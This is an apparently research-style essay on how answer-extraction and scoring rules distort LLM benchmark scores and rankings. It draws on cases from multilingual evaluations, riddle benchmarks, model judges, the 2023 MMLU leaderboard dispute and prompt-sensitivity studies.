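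The flaw affects the models very differently. Gemma 3-27B lost 9.8 points overall, nearly all of it from a 24.3-point drop on MathVista. It scored slightly higher in the Indian languages than in English on ScienceQA. Its apparent weakness in Indian languages could therefore be mostly a scoring error. GPT-4o lost about 7 points on each of the other two sets, where this flaw doesn't apply, so at least part of its drop has another cause.

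Translation also damaged the questions. A step meant to protect units of measurement treated the last letter of "Yes" as a unit, which garbled that option in all 77 questions that had it. A language model that compared 300 translated questions with the originals found a major error or omission in 19%, though native speakers have not confirmed this. Such mistakes lower scores in every Indian language, and a better extractor can't fix them.

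The comparison between Dravidian and Indo-Aryan languages is more reliable than the comparison with English, because the scoring flaw affected all six Indian languages almost equally. The difference between the two groups is modest for most models. For four of the eight models, the Dravidian languages still score lower even if every extraction failure counts as correct, but for two of those four the remaining gap is less than half a point.

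### Korean answers without a box

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports an even sharper contrast between English and Korean. The paper introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 existing benchmarks, and compares open-weight models on about 33,000 English and 21,500 Korean questions. For questions with a short answer or fixed options, models were prompted to put the answer in `\boxed{}`.

Gemma-3-4B-It rarely followed the required answer format in Korean, and extraction failed on 97.99% of its Korean replies, compared with 13.33% of its English ones. The researchers initially counted these failures as wrong answers because following instructions in a language partly tests ability in that language. They then extended their Korean extraction rules to accept endings such as "정답은 B 입니다" ("The answer is B") and rescored all the stored replies.

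In one of the paper's tables, Gemma's Korean failure rate after this change is 1.14%. The rate fell from 66.77% to 14.81% for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and from 12.64% to 9.28% for the 32-billion-parameter one, leaving every model below 15%. But in a second table, 43.40% of Gemma's Korean replies and 46.90% of the smaller Olmo model's had neither a box nor an answer that the rules could find. The two tables can't both describe the final rules, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

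The researchers also read 160 of the remaining failures, ten per model, and found a valid answer in only two. The others contained irrelevant explanations, repeated the options or gave no answer, so it is reasonable to count them as wrong. If Gemma's lower failure rate after the repair is right, counting its earlier failures as wrong was unfair, because the new rules could extract something from almost all of its replies. The researchers report no similar check of the answers that the new rules extracted.

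*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* still concludes that the differences between its Korean and English rankings are mostly real. The Korean rankings before and after rescoring had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 (1 means the same order), and the correlation was at least 0.98 however the questions were divided. Most of the small changes came from Gemma.

That supports the conclusion about the ranking as a whole but is much weaker evidence about any single model. If the last of 15 models moves up two places and nothing else changes, the correlation is still 0.99. A model's score can also rise a lot without the model passing many others. Someone choosing a small model for Korean users would care about Gemma's corrected score, which the correlation hardly reflects.

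### Riddles with several right answers

CulturalRiddles asked for open answers rather than multiple-choice letters, so the scorer had to handle names and wording in 51 languages. The benchmark has 6,191 riddles from 62 communities. Nguyen and colleagues tested 28 model configurations on most of them, and native speakers marked 68,067 different answers. Two model judges marked the remaining answers, which received a score only if the judges agreed.

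Comparing each reply with the reference answer, ignoring capitals, missed about 47% of the replies that eventually counted as correct. The missed replies include synonyms, alternative names and answers that the riddle's author hadn't thought of, as well as correct answers inside longer sentences. The replies that rules or native speakers marked correct divide as follows.

| Why the reply got full credit | Replies | Share |
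|---|---|---|
| It matched the reference answer | 28,049 | 56.8% |
| A native speaker accepted it without recording a type | 12,636 | 25.6% |
| It was a different valid answer | 8,187 | 16.6% |
| It was correct but in English | 515 | 1.0% |
| Other | 19 | 0.0% |

No category covers replies that give the reference answer with extra words around it. Some of these replies are probably among the 12,636 without a type. Others are among the "different valid answers", such as "Schicksalstag der Deutschen", which contains the whole reference answer. An extractor could recover "Schicksalstag" from that phrase, but it could not recover an official name from a reply that gives only a nickname. Recognizing nicknames as correct requires a longer list of accepted answers or a reader who knows the culture.

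A program could make a first estimate by searching the accepted replies for the reference answer. It would miss cases in languages where word endings change, so native speakers would have to check a sample.

Human and model review raised most models' accuracy by 64% to 166% relative to exact matching, which had missed 39% to 62% of their correct answers. The increase was generally larger for weaker models, so exact matching exaggerated how far they trailed the best ones. After review, Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking moved from fifth place to third.

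More generous marking did not remove the differences between languages. After review, average accuracy fell from 37.0% in the languages with the most web pages to 30.8%, 18.0% and 12.7% in groups with progressively fewer. No model got more than 22% of the riddles right in Lumasaba (Uganda) or Mongondow (Indonesia).

Nguyen and colleagues gave five models English translations of riddles from five of the hardest communities. Accuracy rose from 22.1% to 32.4%, but the same models averaged about 69% on riddles from communities whose languages are common online. Translation should remove most problems with scripts and foreign-language instructions, yet it closed only about a fifth of the gap. The models probably lacked much of the knowledge the riddles required.

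### How well judges read other languages

A model judge can handle scripts and word endings that fixed rules mishandle. On answers marked by two native speakers, the two model judges in CulturalRiddles agreed with a human marker about as closely, on average, as the two people agreed with each other. Each judge's kappa with a human marker was between 0.79 and 0.81, compared with 0.80 between the two people.

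On a larger sample, agreement between judges and native speakers varied widely by community, from 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. Agreement among native speakers also varied. Two Ukrainian speakers agreed at only 0.59, while the Luganda speakers agreed completely. Low agreement between a judge and native speakers may therefore be partly due to riddles that are hard for anyone to mark.

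Each judge rejected 25% to 29% of the answers that native speakers had called different but valid, compared with about 5% of those they had simply called correct. This matters for cultural questions because the judges were more likely to reject valid answers that only someone from the community would recognise. If these rejection rates held for all the correct replies in the table above, a single judge would wrongly reject about 6% of them, whereas exact matching missed 43%.

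The two judges shared about two thirds of their mistakes, which limits how many errors using both can remove. They were also too lenient with the strongest models, probably because a strong model's wrong answers sound more plausible. Both judges accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected, and 6.9% of GPT-5.5's.

Disagreement between the judges was still a useful warning. Native speakers disagreed with each other on 27% of the answers that divided the judges, about eight times the rate for answers on which the judges agreed. An evaluator who can afford only a little human marking should start with the answers that divide the judges, then add a random sample from each language, since the judges can agree and both be wrong. Adding ten marked examples to the judges' prompt made almost no difference.

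These results come from short answers to riddles, and a judge that works well on them may fail on another task. For example, Yeom and colleagues' judge was far too lenient on multiple-choice questions, and probably more lenient in Hindi than in English.

### Hedged answers about customs

There is little direct evidence about hedged replies to questions about customs. The Indian audit covers mathematics and science, MGSM covers arithmetic, and the riddles mostly ask for a name. BenchHub includes questions about Korean culture, but its failure rates don't separate hedged answers from missing boxes. None of the four gives raw and extracted accuracy by language for hedged replies about customs.

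The failure rates from these studies can't fill the gap. A Bengali digit that a parser misses is still a definite answer, and the repair is mechanical, but a hedged reply may need interpretation even after a program has found the right sentence. A Japanese model might answer the dinner question with "失礼とされることが多いです" ("It is often considered rude"). The reply contains no option letter and none of the option's wording. A reader has to decide that "rude" means "not acceptable" here, and that "often" describes the usual view rather than a minority's.

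Models may also hedge more in some languages than in others, or more about some countries. A higher failure rate in Japanese could come from the grammar of polite Japanese, from real disagreement in Japan, or from the model's lack of information about the custom. PolyJudge-Uncertain tested hedges in Hindi and Bengali, but only phrases such as "I think" before a plain fact.

A study could separate these causes by asking about each country's customs in both English and the local language. Native speakers would then apply the five-step rule for annotators to a random sample of the failures and of the readable replies. For each combination of language and country, the study would need to publish the raw, extracted and hidden accuracy, and the share of replies annotators coded as "no choice".

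## How extraction changes rankings and other comparisons

Researchers use benchmark scores to compare models, prompts, training methods and languages, and they often care more about the ranking than about any single score. Extraction errors may lower every score without changing the ranking, or they may rank a worse model above a better one.

### When an error reverses a ranking

Let θ be a model's true accuracy, as a careful human reader would score it. Let L be its net lost credit, meaning the points the extractor wrongly takes away minus the points it wrongly adds. The measured score is then θ − L. If model P is better than model Q, Q still comes out ahead when

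L_P − L_Q > θ_P − θ_Q

Extraction reverses the ranking of models P and Q only if P loses more credit than Q by a margin larger than P's true lead. Suppose both models answer 1,000 questions, P explains its answers while Q mostly gives bare letters, and the extractor never misreads an answer.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Correct replies, according to a human reader | 780 | 740 |
| Extraction failures | 120 | 10 |
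| Correct replies among the failures | 90 | 5 |
| Score under strict scoring | 69.0% | 73.5% |

P is 4 points better than Q but appears 4.5 points worse, because the extractor missed correct replies worth 9 points for P and only half a point for Q. If both had lost 9 points, P would still lead by 4. If the extractor had missed a fifth of each model's correct replies, P would have scored 62.4% and Q 59.2%, so P would still lead, but by only 3.2 points.

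The upper bound provides a quick check on a published ranking. If there are no misreadings, a model that trails by d points under strict scoring can be better only if its extraction failure rate is above d percent. P trails by 4.5 points and has a failure rate of 12%, so someone should read its extraction failures before trusting the ranking.

An extractor used on every model can still wrongly reject more correct answers from some models than from others. Hugging Face's old mathematics scorer lowered the scores of DeepSeek's models far more than those of most others. Reviewing the CulturalRiddles answers moved Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking from fifth place to third.

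Extraction often doesn't change how models rank. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on finding mistakes in medical text, and only nine of 240 runs had failure rates above 5%. The researchers scored the runs once with the failures left out and once with random answers in their place. The models' rates of locating errors changed by less than three points, and their ranking stayed the same.

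### The 2023 dispute over MMLU

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. The leaderboard also ranked Falcon, a rival model, above LLaMA. According to Analytics India Magazine, the researcher Yao Fu reran the test and found LLaMA ahead of Falcon.

The company's account, Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, compares three programs that all claimed to measure MMLU:

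- The original code, from MMLU's creators, compared the probabilities of the letters A to D and took the highest.
- HELM, from Stanford, took the model's most likely next token out of its whole vocabulary and gave a point only if that was the right letter.
- The Evaluation Harness, from the non-profit EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the complete options, including both letter and text. The leaderboard used this one.

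In one example, the correct letter was more probable than the other three letters, but the model's most likely next token was "Zygote". The original code would give a point for this and HELM would not.

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
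| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Falcon-40B beat LLaMA-65B by 3.9 points under the Harness but trailed it by 6.6 and 7.8 points under the other two programs. The Harness scored LLaMA-65B about 15 points lower than the other two did and Falcon-40B only 3 to 4 points lower, while it scored Falcon-7B several points higher. The difference in errors between LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B was large enough to reverse their ranking.

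The original code and HELM gave scores within 2.4 points of each other for all eight models tested. Every prompt contained five solved questions, which probably made a letter the most likely next token almost every time. The Harness prompts left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices", so the scoring rule may not explain the whole difference. None of the three programs had to find an answer inside an explanation, but the dispute showed that the name "MMLU" alone doesn't specify how a score was measured.

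Volunteers then changed the Harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard. Harness scores from before and after the change are therefore not comparable.

Evaluators can now choose from several shared programs. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) argues for using them because independent researchers often couldn't reproduce developers' scores. In one case, they got 65.22% where Google's Gemini paper reported 71.8%. Many developers had published too little about their prompts for anyone to find the cause of such differences. Hugging Face has archived the leaderboard, on which it evaluated more than 11,000 models, and maintains an evaluation program called lighteval.

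The Harness is still used, though not always with token probabilities. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) builds its tests on it and prompts both open and commercial models to write the answer letter.

### Comparisons that change the format of replies

When researchers compare two prompts or training methods, the model's writing usually changes along with what it gets right. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on a classification task with different numbers of worked examples. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the model misses labels or assigns wrong ones.

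| Worked examples | Extraction failures, old parser | F1, old parser | F1, corrected parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 0.26 | 0.79 |

The old parser failed when a colon and formatting marks came before the label, and the model wrote these more often when it saw more examples. With the corrected parser, failures were at most 2% in all these rows. Five examples still lowered the model's score, but by 0.12 instead of 0.54. With no examples, the correction also gave Llama the best score of any model in the study.

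Training data can have a similar effect. In *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), a model trained on one of the paper's own text collections scored 30.3% on MMLU, and one trained on seven passes through a rival collection, Cosmopedia-v2, scored 15.2%. But the extractor found a single valid answer in 99.5% of the first model's replies and only 62.5% of the second's. If the invalid replies counted as wrong, accuracy on the valid replies was about 30% and 24%, a gap of about 6 points instead of 15.

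The extractor was probably not at fault here. When the researchers used two other language models to reread the Cosmopedia model's replies, they found valid answers in about 73% of them, but the model's score rose by only about a point, so most of the replies with missing answers did not contain a correct one. The comparison fairly shows that one model gives a usable answer more often, but it exaggerates the difference in their knowledge.

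### Do short answers make models more accurate?

Some users tell chatbots to write like cavemen, without articles or grammar, to save money on output. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) tested this in *CAVEWOMAN*, using eight models and 11,465 questions from five benchmarks. In one condition they deleted words from the question, and in the other they left the question unchanged and told the model to shorten its reply. Each condition had a normal-length baseline and four levels of compression. They extracted the answers with regular expressions and scored them strictly.

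In 45 of the 80 combinations of eight models, five benchmarks and two conditions, the extractor found an answer in fewer than 95% of the baseline replies. Compression could therefore raise a score just by making answers easier to find. The clearest examples come from the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU, where models wrote either in full sentences or in a telegraphic style without articles, conjunctions or prepositions.

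| Model | Score, full sentences | Score, telegraphic | Change in share of replies read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36.5% | 71.9% | +38.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 85.1% | +16.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.9% | 66.6% | +14.1 points |

The extractor extracted an answer from 49% of Gemma's full-sentence replies and 88% of its telegraphic ones. Among those replies, accuracy rose from about 74% to 82%, so most of the 35-point gain disappears. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also seemed to improve, from 80.4% to 92.7%. But the extractor found no answer in 14.6% of its full-sentence replies, so its full-sentence accuracy could be anywhere from 80.4% to 95.0%, and brevity may not have helped at all.

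Some of the replies that the extractor couldn't parse may have contained no answer. Models had to reason in full sentences within 400 tokens and put the answer last, so a long explanation could use up the limit before the answer appeared. If that happened often, brevity helped models finish but didn't make them better at science. Adeyemi and colleagues sensibly report a gain only when the extractor could parse at least 95% of the baseline replies.

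Their two baselines also produced a real ranking reversal. The baseline for shortened questions asked only for an accurate and complete answer. The baseline for shortened replies asked for step-by-step reasoning and a last line starting with "Answer:". These are the scores on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, with the questions at full length in both cases:

| Model | No format requested | "Answer:" line requested |
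|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.8% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 97.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.4% | 95.1% |

GPT-4o fell from first of the three to last. The second prompt also encouraged reasoning, but that is unlikely to explain Sonnet's 61-point improvement on problems this easy. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, Sonnet scored 88.2% when the prompt specified an answer format and 1.0% when it didn't. Without a specified format, the extractor found an answer in only 3.7% of replies.

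### Is sensitivity to prompts a scoring error?

In 2023 Sclar and colleagues reported that trivial changes to a prompt's capitalisation, spacing and separators can produce large changes in accuracy. According to *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), they recommended that evaluators report the variation across several plausible formats instead of a score from a single format.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The templates varied the instruction wording, the option labels and the way of asking for an answer. They then compared conventional scoring with scoring by a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

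Gemma 2 9B scored from 25% to 90% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, depending on the template used with conventional scoring. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with conventional scoring and half a point with the judge.

They also measured how well each pair of templates agreed on the ranking of the models, using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

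K is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's ranks under the two templates. If two neighbours in a ranking of four models swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. The table gives the average over all pairs of templates, for seven models on MATH and four on the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
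| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On the three multiple-choice benchmarks (the first three rows), the conventional method compared the probabilities of the options and ignored the written reply. Several templates included an instruction to begin with words such as "I have chosen option", so the scorer was probably comparing options at a point where the model was about to write something else. NarrativeQA gives better evidence about rigid text matching, because its answers are short free text about stories and its scorer counts shared words. "Fifty years" gets half credit when the reference answer is "50 years".

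The MATH result shows that a judge isn't always necessary. Its fixed rules compared answers symbolically and gave rankings as stable as the judge's.

Three students checked the judge by marking answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Their majority marks agreed well with the judge's (kappa 0.92). But only 73% of the questions had the same mark under every template, and only 52% did on GPQA Diamond. The models' answers changed with the prompt, but the changes largely cancelled out in the averages. Hua and colleagues make a good case that average scores are steadier than earlier studies suggested, but a researcher who wants to know whether a model can answer a specific question should still ask it in several ways.

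A later study gives a different but compatible explanation. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the permitted labels. On multiple-choice questions, scores varied by 20% to 30% across the minimal prompts and by 2% to 3% across the others. With the minimal prompts, models also gave the permitted labels very low probabilities. A vague prompt makes an unexpected answer format more likely, and a rigid scorer then marks the answer wrong because of its format.

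Romanou and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that some sensitivity is real. They altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table shows how many points a model lost, on average, under the most damaging change of each kind.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
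| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5, which is consistent with Hua and colleagues' results. Typos hurt every model, and a better extractor is unlikely to recover those points, because the typos made the question harder to read. The default setting gave each word a 50% chance of being changed, which produces more typos than most users would make. Extra characters, such as five quotation marks at each end of the prompt, may have made Llama 3.1 8B choose worse answers or write them in a form the scorer couldn't parse. Failure rates for each kind of change would help distinguish these two explanations.

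A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. The effect is smaller than this figure suggests, because even a swap between two nearly equal models counts as a change in ranking. The rank correlations were 0.87 to 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation and split words, but only 0.63 to 0.67 for added quotation marks and line breaks.

Replacing a rigid scorer with a judge adds another prompt that can affect the result. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two GPT models which of two replies was better, using two equivalent prompts. Each judge preferred the same reply under both prompts on only seven or eight of ten questions. The test was small, and choosing between two replies is harder than checking one against a reference answer. Judges with a reference answer seem steadier. When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the ARC-Challenge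 scores hardly changed.

### Eleven million survey answers

Extraction errors don't always affect the conclusion. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) had two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, imitate respondents to the European Social Survey. The models received descriptions of 685 respondents from each of 30 countries and answered 42 questions as each person, always with a single number. For each question, Wang calculated the correlation between the models' country averages and the real ones, then took the median across the questions.

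The extractor took the first number in each reply and rejected it if it was outside the scale. To test this rule, Wang parsed 11.3 million stored replies again and rescored every rejected one in four other ways:

- the last number in the reply;
- the number after an answer marker;
- the only number within the scale, if there was exactly one;
- the first number within the scale.

No median correlation moved by more than 0.013 in any of the 15 experimental conditions. Two identical runs differed by more than that, typically by 0.060 per question.

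Correlations between averages can survive errors that would ruin an accuracy score. Suppose the extractor misreads a share e of the replies from every country, and the wrong numbers average m. A country's average changes from x to

x′ = (1 − e)x + em

If an extractor misreads the same share of each country's replies as the same number, the averages all shrink and shift in the same way, which doesn't change their correlation with the real survey. For example, if three countries average 6, 5 and 4, and the extractor reads a fifth of each country's replies as 0, the averages become 4.8, 4.0 and 3.2, but the correlation stays the same. If the model had predicted 60% of individual answers correctly and 0 was never the right answer, its accuracy would fall to 48%, assuming the misreadings affect right and wrong answers at the same rate.

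The protection fails when the error rate varies by country. If the extractor read half of the first country's replies as 0, but a fifth of the other countries' replies, the first country's average would drop to 3.0 and it would move from first place to last.

Wang's result also has a simpler explanation. In 14 of the 15 conditions, the extractor had rejected at most 1.24% of replies, so there was little to rescore. In the other condition, Llama was prompted to predict how "this person" would respond, and the extractor rejected 22.7% of its replies, compared with 0.01% when Llama spoke as the person. Fewer than a quarter of the rejected replies contained any number within the scale, so no extraction rule could have recovered most of them.

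In that condition, the missing answers did change a conclusion. They were concentrated in questions with wide response scales, where the models' country averages otherwise matched the survey best. The median correlation was 0.17 over all 42 questions and zero over the 19 questions where more than 80% of replies were readable. Wang therefore doesn't use the condition to judge whether the change of perspective matters.

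The rescoring covered only rejected replies. If a model wrote a stray number within the scale before its real answer, the original rule would have accepted the stray number and the rescoring would have missed the error. The small changes show that Wang's correlations depended little on the rule for rejected replies, but not that individual answers were extracted correctly.

### Frontier models and small open models

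Small open models have most of the highest failure rates, but a model's size does not reliably predict its rate. The table gives more of the extraction failure rates, in percent, from Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2026).

| Model | ARC-Easy | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 98.7 | 83.0 | 69.9 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 0.0 | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3 3B | 5.2 | 32.4 | 47.4 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.0 | 12.5 | 14.5 |
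| Gemma-3 27B | 0.0 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Apertus 8B | 0.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Apertus 70B | 0.1 | 21.2 | 12.3 |

The largest EuroLLM and Gemma models failed much less often than the smallest, but Apertus 70B failed more often than Apertus 8B. On hard questions, several of these failure rates are larger than the usual gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

A parser's low failure rate can also depend on a permissive fallback rule. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) studies copies of the same model discussing multiple-choice questions. Its parser, which could fall back on the last valid letter in a reply, found no answer in only 15 of 3,000 replies from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When the researchers removed the fallback, they could identify the majority answer both before and after the discussion in only 957 of 1,620 records, and most of the missing answers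 were in long Qwen discussions. Removing the fallback also changed the category of 5.75% of those 957 records, for example from a discussion that corrected the group's answer to one that didn't.

Frontier models can usually follow a format, so their failure rates depend more on the evaluator's prompt and the type of question. One pipeline extracted a result from 99.9% of replies by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave almost no extractable answers on CommonsenseQA when the prompt didn't specify a format, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a failure rate of 22.3% in *AMEL*, often because its replies were conditional. Questions about customs also tend to get conditional replies.

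Extraction failures on 0.1% of replies can't reverse even a half-point gap between two models, but failures on 22.3% could reverse almost any gap between two leading models. A ranking with that many failures needs a person to check them.
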